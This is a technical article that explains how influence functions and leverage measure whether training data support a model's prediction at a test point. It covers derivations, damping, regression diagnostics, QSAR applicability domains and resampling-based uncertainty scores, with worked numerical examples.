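# Influence functions as a measure of whether training data cover a test point

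## What coverage means and what an influence function computes

An influence function estimates how much a trained model's output on one input would change if a single training example were given slightly more or less weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find observations with an outsized effect on a fitted model, and in 2017 deep learning researchers began using it to trace predictions back to training data. Several research groups have since used it to judge whether the training data support a given prediction at all. The input being examined is the *test point*, or query. Its *coverage* is the degree to which the training data determine and support the model's prediction there.

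In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) deliberately created a case of poor coverage. They fitted a logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, to the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not, so three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The resulting model made wrong predictions for many of the children in the test set. Yet it outputs a probability for a child just as it does for a sixty-year-old, and that probability can be just as close to 0 or 1. A doctor given such a prediction would reasonably want to know whether the training data support it.

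### Four things that "covered" can mean

The doctor's question can be read as asking whether the training set contains patients like this one. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, call this the density criterion. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) isolates it with two training sets of equal size that differ only in where their data lie. One spreads over the whole input space, while the other has no data in the outermost shell, where about 20% of the evaluation points lie. By the density criterion, the children are close to uncovered, since only four in 20,000 patients are children.

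The doctor might instead be asking whether the data determine the answer. *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) calls a prediction *underdetermined* when many different predictions are equally consistent with the training data, the model architecture and the loss function. For example, suppose we train the same network twenty times from different random seeds. If the copies fit the training data equally well but disagree about a new input, something other than the data determined each copy's answer.

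Schulam and Saria also describe a local fit criterion, which counts a prediction as reliable if the model makes small errors on the training examples that resemble the input. A prediction can fail this criterion even when the training data contain many similar inputs and firmly determine the prediction. For example, if half of a thousand near-identical patients returned to hospital, every well-fitted model will put the probability of return near one half, which is far from the actual outcome for each patient.

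Finally, coverage may mean that the training set contains the fact or property the right answer depends on. This is the natural reading for language models, where a user wants to know whether a claim in the model's output was in its training data.

Madras and colleagues ran an experiment with photographs in which these meanings conflict. From CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, they selected training images in which every man wore glasses and no woman did, and trained a network to recognise men. Its error rate was 3% on new photographs that kept the pattern and 98% on photographs that broke it. With only two possible answers, a 98% error rate on those photographs means that the network gave the answer matching the glasses nearly every time. Going by the face or by the glasses would have fitted the training data perfectly. Distance in pixels to the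 nearest ordinary photograph barely separated the two groups of new photographs, with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So similar inputs existed and the network fitted them very well, but the data did not determine the prediction because they included no example that broke the pattern, such as a man without glasses.

*AmbiModBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the effects of gene perturbations, formalizes the same distinction. It measures how far a test gene is from the training genes and, separately, how much responses can vary among genes with nearby representations. If two genes have identical representations but different responses, the second quantity is infinite, and being close to the training set does not help.

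A fact can also be in the training data without measurably supporting the model's answer. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found that a training passage had a significant influence on a completion only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. When the order was reversed, the influence fell to nearly zero. Suppose a corpus names an opera and then its composer, and a user gives the composer and asks for the opera. A text search would find the sentence, so the fact would seem to be covered, but the sentence's estimated influence on the answer would be close to zero.

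Coverage, as defined at the outset, depends mainly on whether the data fix the prediction, and it also requires identifiable examples that support the prediction. In conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's output into a set or interval of plausible answers, coverage instead means how often that set or interval contains the truth. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) stresses that this is an average over repeated draws of training and test data and implies nothing about any one fixed input. Conformal coverage also depends on the test data coming from the same source as the calibration data. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports on kidney disease models with a 90% coverage target. A random forest's intervals contained the truth for 97% of patients in the original test set but for about 21% of patients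 from another source. Intervals can therefore have good conformal coverage on average even when a particular patient has no coverage in the sense used here.

### Loss, curvature and flat directions

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, written together as a vector $\theta$. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model with those parameters does on an example $z$. Training is a search for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize $R(\theta)$, the average loss over the $n$ training examples.

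The *gradient* of the loss, $\nabla L$, lists its slope with respect to each parameter. The gradient of $R$ is zero at a minimum. The *Hessian* $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, and it describes how the slope changes as the parameters move, or how curved the loss surface is. It has one row and one column per parameter, so even a logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, with 7,840 parameters, has a Hessian with over 61 million entries.

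Every such matrix has a set of perpendicular *eigenvectors*, directions in parameter space along which the curvature acts separately, and each has an eigenvalue giving the amount of curvature. A direction with a large eigenvalue is *sharp*, meaning that a small step along it raises the training loss steeply. Along a *flat* direction, with an eigenvalue near zero, the parameters can move a long way while the training loss hardly changes. The cutoff between sharp and flat is a matter of choice. These directions matter for coverage because the training data, as Schulam and Saria put it, strongly determine the parameters in sharp directions, whereas they constrain them only weakly in flat ones.

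For example, suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the two features are equal in every training example, and the best fit has $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. Then the weights $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(50,-48)$ all fit equally well. They all predict 2 for a new input with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, but they predict 1, 2 and 50 for an input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. If the loss is half the squared error and each feature has an average square of 1, the Hessian is a two-by-two matrix of ones. Its sharp direction is $(1,1)$, with eigenvalue 2, and its flat direction is $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalue 0. The gradient of the first prediction, $(1,1)$, lies in the sharp direction. The gradient of the second, $(1,0)$, has equal components in the two directions, and the flat component lets the prediction take any value without changing the fit to the training data.

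Madras and colleagues ran this kind of test on four tabular datasets. They added features to the training data that were exact combinations of existing ones. At test time, they broke this relationship but drew each added feature from its usual range of values, so each feature still looked ordinary on its own.

### Deriving the influence formula

Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that $R$ is smooth and strictly convex, with a single lowest point. Neural networks violate this assumption, which changes what the estimate means.

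Start by giving one training example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters shift to $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, which minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$. Because $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ is a minimum, the gradient there must vanish:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is also zero. Differentiating at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

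$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The example pulls the parameters in the direction that lowers its own loss, and the curvature due to the training set as a whole determines how far they go. It remains to convert a shift in parameters into a shift in some output $f$ at the test point. By the chain rule,

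$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

This is the influence of $z$ on $f$. Each example has weight $1/n$ in the training average, so removing $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, and the predicted change in the output is $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/n$. The actual change, after deleting $z$ and retraining, is the *leave-one-out effect*.

For the simplest possible model, an average, we can compare the formula's prediction with the exact change. If $\theta$ is a single number and the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$, then $\hat\theta$ is the mean of the data, $H = 1$, and the influence of $z$ on the mean is $z - \hat\theta$. The formula predicts that deleting $z$ will move the mean by $(\hat\theta - z)/n$. The actual change is $(\hat\theta - z)/(n-1)$, so with a hundred data points the prediction is 1% too small. Koh and Liang compared predicted and actual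 changes for a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They took a misclassified test image and the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, then removed each training image in turn and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

Writing the formula in terms of the eigenvectors $v_j$ of the Hessian and their eigenvalues $h_j$ shows better what it measures:

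$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\sum_j \frac{(v_j^\top \nabla f)\,(v_j^\top \nabla L(z))}{h_j}.$$

A training example influences a test point only through directions that their gradients share, and the inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the loss is flat than to those in which it curves sharply. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. An example can move the parameters further in a direction that barely changes the loss on the rest of the data.

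An example that the model fits perfectly has a loss gradient of zero, so it has no influence on any test point, however similar the two are. In logistic regression, the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gives the correct label, so an example fitted at 99% has its gradient scaled by 0.01. Badly fitted examples and outliers therefore dominate the ranking by influence.

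The other consequence is that a list of influential examples can appear to support an arbitrary answer. In the two-feature model, every training gradient is a multiple of $(1,1)$ and has no flat component. With a small correction that makes the Hessian invertible, each training example's influence on the prediction at $(1,0)$ is exactly half its influence on the prediction at $(1,1)$. The data determine the prediction at $(1,1)$ but not the one at $(1,0)$, and we can't tell this from the influence values. Detecting the problem requires measuring the flat part of the test gradient directly.

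### Signs, outputs and damping

Papers use different sign conventions. If $f$ is the loss at the test point, a positive $\mathcal{I}_f(z)$ means that extra weight on $z$ raises that loss, so the example harms the prediction, and a negative value means that it helps. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses this convention. Koh and Liang often report the negative instead, so helpful examples have positive values. The sign also depends on whether a copy of the example is added or the example is removed, because the two effects are equal and opposite to first order, as Grosse and colleagues note.

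The choice of $f$ matters more. Computing the loss at the test point requires the correct label, which a user who doubts a prediction usually doesn't have. One remedy is to use the prediction itself, or the raw score that the model computes before converting it to a probability. Influence then measures whether a training example pushes that output up or down, but not whether the change is good. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) keeps the loss but substitutes the model's own answer for the missing label. This bases the calculation on what the model did, which is the right target if the worry is that it did something odd.

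Measuring influence on the test loss also makes influences smaller when the model is confident. In logistic regression, the loss gradient shrinks with confidence at a test point just as it does at a training point. If the model gives the correct label 99% probability, every training example will have a small influence because the loss is already near zero. The ranking of examples for that test point doesn't change, since their influences all shrink by the same factor, but anyone who compares raw totals between test points could mistake confidence for lack of coverage. Measuring influence on the model's raw score instead avoids this.

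*Damping* is the small correction mentioned above. If any eigenvalue is zero, the Hessian has no inverse, and Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, note that this is the typical situation in neural networks. The standard repair is to replace $H$ with $H + \lambda I$, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue and is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. Koh and Liang used $\lambda = 0.01$ for a small image network. Schulam and Saria chose $\lambda$ so that the smallest eigenvalue was at least one. (The two figures are not comparable, because the first pair average the loss over examples and the second pair add it up.)

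Damping caps the weight of any flat direction at $1/\lambda$, provided there is no negative curvature. Flat directions are where the data leave predictions undetermined, so besides stabilizing the computation, $\lambda$ partly determines how strongly an undetermined prediction shows up in the computed influence. Madras and colleagues go further and argue that a nearly singular Hessian is a clear signal of extrapolation, and that methods which smooth away the near-singularity discard this evidence.

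### From robust statistics to machine learning

*The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) studies what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator, to find how sensitive the estimator is to small departures from the assumed model. In the form that Singh and colleagues quote from Hampel's later work, one mixes a small share $\epsilon$ of a single point $z$ into the data distribution, divides the resulting change in the statistic by $\epsilon$, and takes the limit as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. For the mean, this gives $z$ minus the mean, as above.

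Working on practical data analysis, Cook (1977) proposed in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* deleting each observation in turn and measuring how far the fitted coefficients move relative to their statistical uncertainty. An algebraic identity makes it unnecessary to refit the regression each time. One example used US employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 had the largest standardised residual, but deleting it moved the coefficients much less than deleting 1951, which Cook noted was the first full year of the Korean War. Towards the end, the paper adapts the measure to compare predictions at any chosen input with and without a given observation. This change in prediction is the quantity that matters for coverage, and it was first applied to deep networks forty years later.

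The two traditions did not merge smoothly. Cook (1986) wrote that Hampel's curve was valuable for designing robust estimators but might be "more of a hindrance than a help" for diagnosing particular datasets, because it relies on a suitable functional of the true underlying distribution. The datasets in this literature were tiny by later standards; Koh and Liang cite an example from 1980 with 24 observations and 10 parameters.

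Koh and Liang mainly contributed a way to compute the formula at scale. Multiplying a Hessian by a vector takes about as much computation as a gradient, and can be done without writing out the Hessian. Repeating such products approximates $H^{-1}\nabla f$, which one computes once per test point and then multiplies with the gradient of each training example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, calls the result the deep-learning version of the influence curve.

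### Why the signal counts as interpretable

Most measures of reliability return only a number, but an influence calculation also returns a ranked list of training examples that a person can read. In the hospital study, Koh and Liang picked a child whose outcome the model had predicted wrongly and computed the influence of every training patient on that prediction. The four children in the training set were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient on the list. The one who had not returned to hospital pushed the prediction towards the right answer, and the other three pushed it strongly away. Inspecting the model's coefficients had not revealed this, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child. The very large influences here are a sign of thin coverage, because if deleting one record would move a prediction a long way, little other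 data supports it.

The list can also distinguish two models that give the same answer. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish. One was built on a large image network, and the other used a simpler method that compares pixels. Both correctly classified a photograph of a clownfish. For the pixel method, influence fell with pixel distance from the photograph, and the most helpful training images resembled it only superficially. For the network, the two most helpful images shared the distinctive features of clownfish, and some of the other helpful images were of dogs. *From Approximation to Emergence* states more generally that the examples can reveal whether a prediction rests on a meaningful resemblance or on an accident of background or lighting.

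The person reading the list still has to make that judgement, which is easier when the list is short. In language models of up to 52 billion parameters, Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many training sequences, so the few a person has time to read account for much less of the prediction than the four children did.

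## Linear regression, where influence and coverage can be computed exactly

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of an input's features, $x^\top\theta$, and least squares picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors on the training data. This model has exact formulas for the effect of deleting a training example and for how firmly the data determine a prediction. We can therefore compute exactly how influence changes as coverage gets worse.

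Let the $n$ training inputs be the rows of a matrix $X$ with $p$ columns, and let the loss on each example be half its squared error. We sum the losses instead of averaging them because it is simpler here. The Hessian is then $H = X^\top X$, and deleting an example changes its weight by $-1$ instead of $-1/n$. The Hessian depends only on the inputs, so the labels don't affect which directions are sharp and which are flat.

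### Leverage and the hat matrix

The least-squares weights are $\hat\theta = H^{-1}X^\top y$, where $y$ lists the training labels. The prediction at any input $x$ is therefore a weighted sum of those labels:

$$x^\top\hat\theta = \sum_j a_j(x)\,y_j, \qquad a_j(x) = x^\top H^{-1}x_j.$$

If the label of example $j$ rose by one, the prediction at $x$ would rise by $a_j(x)$. This number also appears in the influence function. The gradient of the loss on example $j$ is $-r_jx_j$, where $r_j = y_j - x_j^\top\hat\theta$ is the *residual*, the error that remains after fitting. Substituting this gradient into the influence formula gives $r_j\,a_j(x)$, so $a_j(x)$ is the influence without the factor $r_j$, or the *residual-free influence*.

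Using each training input as the test input gives an $n$-by-$n$ table of these numbers, the *hat matrix* $XH^{-1}X^\top$, which converts the labels $y$ into the fitted values $\hat y$. *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA* (Hoaglin and Welsch, 1978) credits the name to the statistician John Tukey. A diagonal entry $\ell_i = x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$ is the *leverage* of example $i$, the amount its fitted value changes per unit change in its label. The same formula, $\ell(x) = x^\top H^{-1}x$, gives the leverage of an input outside the training set.

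Leverage and residual-free influence are closely related. If we square the influences on a test input and add them up, we get

$$\sum_j a_j(x)^2 = x^\top H^{-1}\Big(\sum_j x_jx_j^\top\Big)H^{-1}x = x^\top H^{-1}x = \ell(x),$$

because the sum in brackets is $H$ itself. If the labels contain independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the prediction is $\sigma^2\sum_j a_j(x)^2$, so leverage is the variance of the prediction in units of the noise. A prediction that averages a hundred labels equally has a leverage of 0.01, while one that copies a single label has a leverage of 1.

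Leverage also measures distance. For a regression with an intercept, *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves that $\ell_i = 1/n + D_i^2/(n-1)$, where $D_i$ is the Mahalanobis distance. This is how far an input lies from the centre of the data, in units of the data's spread in that direction. If no feature is redundant, the leverages of the training examples add up to $p$, so their average is $p/n$. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest looking closely at any example whose leverage is more than twice the average.

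Their example predicts the strength of ten wooden beams from specific gravity and moisture content. Counting the intercept, $p = 3$, so the average leverage is 0.3. Beam 4 has the highest leverage, 0.604. Neither of its features is extreme, but the light beams in this set tend to be damp, and beam 4 is light and dry. Its own label has a weight of 0.604 in its fitted value, and no other label has a weight above 0.28. The squares of the ten weights also add up to 0.604. Beam 6, near the middle of the data, has a leverage of 0.148, and no label has a weight above 0.19 in its fitted value. So even with ten data points, influence is visibly more concentrated for a poorly supported prediction than for a well-supported one.

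### What deleting an example does

Deleting example $i$ and refitting changes the prediction at $x$ by exactly

$$-\frac{r_i\,a_i(x)}{1-\ell_i}.$$

The influence function gives only the numerator, so it understates the change, and the error grows with the leverage of the deleted example. At a leverage of 0.01, the error is about 1%. Deleting beam 4 raises its own fitted value by about 0.26, but the influence function predicts a rise of 0.10. The approximation is worst for isolated examples, which matter most when coverage is thin.

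Two standard diagnostics rescale this change. *Cook's distance* is the 1977 measure of how far the coefficients move:

$$D_i = \frac{r_i^2}{p\,s^2}\,\frac{\ell_i}{(1-\ell_i)^2},$$

where $s^2$ is the estimated noise variance. *DFFITS*, short for "difference in fits", dates from 1980. It takes the change in the example's own fitted value and divides by that value's standard error, with the noise level $s_{(-i)}$ estimated from the other examples:

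$$\mathrm{DFFITS}_i = \frac{r_i}{s_{(-i)}\sqrt{1-\ell_i}}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ell_i}{1-\ell_i}}.$$

A common rule of thumb is to inspect any example where this exceeds $2\sqrt{p/n}$ in size.

Cook's distance and DFFITS both multiply a residual by a function of leverage, so they are poor measures of coverage. Beams 1 and 3 have almost the same leverage, 0.418 and 0.417, so the data support predictions at those two inputs about equally well. But beam 1's residual is about eleven times as large as beam 3's. On Hoaglin and Welsch's figures, Cook's distance is 1.07 for beam 1 and 0.009 for beam 3, and DFFITS is −2.76 for beam 1 and 0.15 for beam 3.

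Cook made a similar point with four hypothetical observations that have the same Cook's distance for different reasons. Their leverages are 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and their residuals, in standard errors, are 1, 1.7, 3 and 5.2. If the model has three parameters and 24 residual degrees of freedom, deleting any one of these observations moves the estimate to the edge of its 95% confidence region. Cook would consider rejecting the last two as outliers, but not the first two, which may matter because their inputs are unusual.

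Cook's version for a chosen test input $z$ has another limitation. It squares the change in the prediction at $z$ and divides by the squared standard error of that prediction, which works out as

$$D_i(z) = p\,D_i\,\rho^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the predictions at $z$ and at $x_i$ under repeated draws of the label noise. Since $\rho^2$ is at most 1, an example whose deletion hardly matters at its own input hardly matters anywhere, in these units. But a correlation does not depend on scale. In a model without an intercept, multiplying every feature of $z$ by ten leaves $D_i(z)$ unchanged, even though the leverage of $z$ becomes a hundred times as large. Standardizing the influence removes the evidence that the model is extrapolating.

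### Marking where a regression may be trusted

We can compute leverage for a new input without knowing its label. Chemists and toxicologists do this with quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models, which predict a chemical's effects from numerical descriptors of its structure. The OECD recommends in its 2007 guidance that every such model have a defined *applicability domain*, the range of chemicals and responses in which it predicts with a given reliability. The OECD (2023) kept this item in its checklist for assessing models.

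A common rule places a chemical outside the domain if its leverage exceeds $3(p+1)/n$, where $p$ now counts the descriptors without the intercept. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, which studies a family of fluorinated industrial chemicals, combines this rule with a check that each descriptor lies within its training range. *Determinants of protein corona adsorption and abundance revealed by interpretable machine learning*, which studies the proteins that coat nanoparticles, uses the same cutoff and also excludes test samples with a standardized residual above three. The residual condition can't be applied to a sample that nobody has measured yet, because it requires the true value.

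Ecologists have used a different cutoff, based on a suggestion of Cook's. Conn, Johnson and Boveng (2015), in *On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data When Making Statistical Predictions*, treat a new input as interpolation if its leverage is no higher than the highest leverage in the training set. For models other than linear regression, they compare prediction variances instead. They tested the idea on simulated animal surveys, in which a model fitted to counts from 45 of 900 grid cells estimated the total population. In one simulated landscape, where the surveyed cells clustered around a base in the middle, the estimate was 57% too high for the whole area but 16% too high within the cells that counted as interpolation.

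The two cutoffs can give very different results. The OECD's guidance describes a simple model that predicts the narcotic effect of alcohols from their molecular weight, fitted to alcohols with two, three, four, six and seven carbon atoms. The guidance classifies pentanol (five carbons) as inside the domain, and methanol (one) and octanol (eight) as outside. The leverages are 0.22 for pentanol, 0.87 for methanol and 0.95 for octanol, and the highest in the training set is 0.59, for heptanol. Using the training maximum as the cutoff therefore gives the same classifications as the guidance. But with one descriptor and five training chemicals, the cutoff $3(p+1)/n$ is 1.2, which would put all three alcohols inside the domain.

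The training maximum has a weakness too, because one strange example can raise it. In *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence*, Plummer (2025) fitted a regression to data on 2,835 abalone, a kind of shellfish, and found two with unusually high leverage. One was recorded as extremely flat and the other as extremely tall, and Plummer thinks both are probably data errors. If they stayed in the training set, a rule based on the maximum would accept predictions for other animals with impossible shapes.

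Leverage also depends on which features the model uses. Conn and colleagues show that if a regression includes the square of a feature, an input in a wide gap between training points can have higher leverage than any of those points. Without the squared feature, an input in the middle of the gap has low leverage because it is close to the centre of the data. So whether a gap in the data counts as a gap in coverage depends on how flexible the model is there.

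Leverage can't reveal that the features omit a property that matters. The OECD gives the example of organic compounds called esters. Simple esters act as narcotics on aquatic organisms, but a halogen atom next to the ester's carbonyl group makes the molecule reactive and much more toxic. Such a chemical may have ordinary values for every descriptor in the model, which is one reason the OECD warns against assuming that every prediction inside the domain is reliable. There is also no universally accepted way to define the domain, according to *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, which covers models of thyroid hormone disruption. About 37% of those models did not explicitly define a domain.

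### An example with three features

Suppose a model has three features and no intercept. A hundred training inputs lie one unit along the first axis, one training input lies one unit along the second, and none has any component along the third. The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 100, 1 and 0. The zero means it has no inverse, so we add damping of $\lambda = 0.1$ and get entries of 100.1, 1.1 and 0.1.

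For a test input one unit along the first axis, each of the hundred training examples on that axis has a residual-free influence of $1/100.1$, or about 0.01, and the single example on the second axis has none. For a unit test input along the second axis, that single example has an influence of $1/1.1$, or about 0.91. For a unit test input along the third axis, every training example has an influence of exactly zero.

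The damped version of leverage, which we call the variance score, is $x^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-1}x$, where $x$ is the gradient of the prediction and $H+\lambda I$ is the damped Hessian.

| Test input along | Training examples there | Influence of each | Sum of squared influences | Variance score, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Variance score, $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
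| Second axis | 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Third axis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

(The two influence columns use $\lambda = 0.1$.)

The variance score rises steadily as coverage gets worse, but the sum of squared influences rises and then drops to zero. Influence is small and diffuse where coverage is good, large and concentrated where coverage is thin, and zero where there is none. A low sum could mean that a hundred examples support the prediction or that none does, and we can't interpret a high or low sum on its own. Summing the influences without squaring them is no better, because the totals for good, thin and absent coverage are 1.00, 0.91 and 0, which barely separate a prediction with a hundred supporting examples from one with a single example.

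Even the full list of influences can fail to show how well the training data cover a test point. Suppose we replace the lone training input with one only 0.1 units along the second axis. Its influence on the unit test input is $0.1/(0.01 + 0.1)$, or 0.91 again. Every influence is the same as before, but the variance score has risen from 0.91 to 9.1, because the model now extrapolates to a point ten times as far from the origin as the only relevant example. For training inputs of intermediate length, the influence is larger than in either case, and it peaks at about 1.6 when the length is about 0.32 units.

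Without damping, the squared influences would add up to the leverage exactly. With damping there is a second term:

$$x^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-1}x = \sum_j a_j(x)^2 + \lambda\,\big\lVert (H+\lambda I)^{-1}x\big\rVert^2,$$

where the $a_j(x)$ now use the damped Hessian too. If we think of damping as a prior belief that the weights are near zero, the first term is the variance due to noise in the labels, and the second is what remains because the prior has to stand in for missing data. Along the first axis the second term is negligible. Along the third axis it is the entire score, and no sum over training examples can recover it.

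If we add a test input with variance score $v$ to the training set with some label and refit, the prediction moves a fraction $v/(1+v)$ of the way to that label. At $\lambda = 0.1$ this is 1% along the first axis, 48% along the second and 91% along the third. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (Tailor, Correia and colleagues, 2025) uses this standard result for damped linear regression before extending it to neural networks.

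Reducing the damping to 0.01 raises the third score from 10 to 100, while the first changes by less than 0.1%. The third score is always $1/\lambda$, so its size depends only on the analyst's choice of damping. The order of the three inputs stays the same, but a fixed cutoff of 50 would accept the third input at one setting and reject it at the other.

The cutoffs from chemistry and ecology disagree about the unit test input on the second axis. The chemistry cutoff, $3(p+1)/n$, is 0.12, so it rejects the input. The ecology cutoff is the highest leverage in the training set, which is 0.91 and belongs to the lone example. It accepts the test input because the two are at the same point. Leverage alone isn't enough to decide whether one example is adequate support, because that also depends on how noisy the labels are and how serious a mistake would be.

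### Putting the residuals back

Researchers normally compute influence functions from the gradient of the training loss, which includes the residual. If the only example on the second axis has a label of 1, and the model is trained with the damping as a penalty on its weights, the second weight is $1/1.1$, or 0.909, and the residual is 0.091. The influence function predicts that deleting the example will lower the prediction on that axis by $0.091 \times 0.909$, or about 0.083. Retraining without the example brings the weight to zero, so the prediction actually falls by 0.909, eleven times as much.

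Weaker damping widens the discrepancy. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the model fits the lone example more closely, with a residual of 0.0099, and the predicted drop shrinks to 0.0098. The actual drop is 0.99, about a hundred times as large. If one of the hundred examples on the first axis has a residual of 1, its influence on the prediction there is 0.01. The only example supporting one prediction therefore has slightly less influence than one of a hundred interchangeable examples supporting another.

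With no damping in training, the model fits the lone example exactly. Its loss-based influence on every prediction is therefore zero, as for any perfectly fitted example, even though it is the only support for predictions along the second axis. Hoaglin and Welsch describe a training example with a leverage of 1 as having a parameter dedicated to it. Cook warns that his distance is "essentially undefined" in this case, because the remaining data no longer determine all the coefficients. The exact deletion formula becomes zero divided by zero, whereas the influence function returns zero, the same value it gives for an irrelevant example.

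One remedy is to rank training examples by residual-free influence, which depends on the inputs and not on how well the model fits their labels. Another is a Bayesian measure that Millar and Stewart proposed in 2007 and that Plummer builds on. It asks how much the whole distribution of plausible parameters would shift if an example's weight changed, where Cook's distance considers only the best estimate. For a linear model with known noise variance, the influence of example $i$ is

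$$\frac{r_i^2\,\ell_i}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\ell_i^2}{2}.$$

The second term isn't zero when the residual is zero, because deleting a perfectly fitted example still leaves the parameters less certain. At $\lambda = 0.1$ this term is about 0.41 for the lone example and 0.00005 for each of the hundred. In Plummer's version for complete deletion, the influence tends to infinity as leverage approaches 1, even if the residual is zero.

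This measure still scores training examples, and none of them lie on the third axis. For test inputs, Plummer proposes a Bayesian form of leverage, which is high when parameter values that are plausible given the data give very different predictions. A classifier could then refuse to answer when this leverage is above some cutoff.

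## Scores for how far the training data leave a prediction open

The exact formulas of linear regression don't apply to a neural network, because its prediction isn't a weighted sum of fixed features. But a small change $\delta$ to the trained parameters $\hat\theta$ changes the prediction by approximately $g(x)^\top \delta$, where $g(x) = \nabla_\theta f(x,\hat\theta)$ is the prediction's gradient. The gradient can therefore replace the feature vector, and the Hessian of the training loss can replace $X^\top X$. Two scores published in 2019 use this substitution. One estimates how much a prediction would vary if the training set had been a different sample from the same source, and the other estimates how much it varies among models that fit the actual training set about equally well.

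### Resampling the training data without retraining

The *bootstrap* is a standard way to measure how much an estimate depends on which examples happened to be sampled. One draws $n$ examples with replacement from the $n$ training examples, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and then refits the model. Repeating this a hundred times gives a hundred predictions for the same test point, and their spread measures the uncertainty, but for a neural network each repetition requires another training run.

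In Resampling Uncertainty Estimation (RUE), Schulam and Saria replace the retraining with influence. A bootstrap sample gives example $i$ a weight $w_i$, the number of times it was drawn, where the original training set gives it a weight of 1. Adding up the influence formula over all these changes in weight gives an estimate of the refitted parameters:

$$\theta^* = \hat\theta - (H+\lambda I)^{-1}\sum_i (w_i - 1)\,\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

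The procedure is then:

1. Compute the loss gradient of every training example and multiply each by the inverse of the damped Hessian. This needs doing only once.
2. Draw a set of bootstrap weights.
3. Shift the parameters by the formula above.
4. Run the network with the shifted parameters on the test point.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 and take the standard deviation of the predictions.

The method needs only a trained model, its derivatives and its training data, so an auditor can apply it to a network that someone else trained. But the changes in the examples' weights are far from infinitesimal. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the examples on average, and the formula just adds up the separate effects of these deletions.

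### Similarity times error

If the prediction responds linearly to the shift and $n$ is large, we can work out the spread without drawing any samples. The bootstrap weights each have a variance of almost 1 and are nearly uncorrelated, so the variance of the prediction is approximately

$$\sigma^2_{\text{RUE}}(x) \approx \sum_i r_i^2\,k(x,x_i), \qquad k(x,x_i) = \big[g(x)^\top (H+\lambda I)^{-1} g(x_i)\big]^2.$$

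(The weights do have small negative correlations, but these contribute nothing if the training gradients add up to zero, as they do at a minimum without a penalty on the parameters.)

Here $r_i$ is the residual of training example $i$, and the quantity in square brackets is the residual-free influence from the previous section. The RUE variance is therefore the sum of the squared ordinary influences. Schulam and Saria interpret $k$ as a model-dependent measure of similarity. In a simulated regression on a saturating curve, they found that examples with similar gradients weren't always close on the horizontal axis.

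The formula combines two of the meanings of coverage introduced earlier. The residuals reflect the local fit criterion, since the score rises when the model makes large errors on training examples similar to the test point. The inverse Hessian roughly reflects the density criterion. For example, with residuals of size 1, a hundred identical training examples give a variance of 0.01 at that input, and four hundred give 0.0025.

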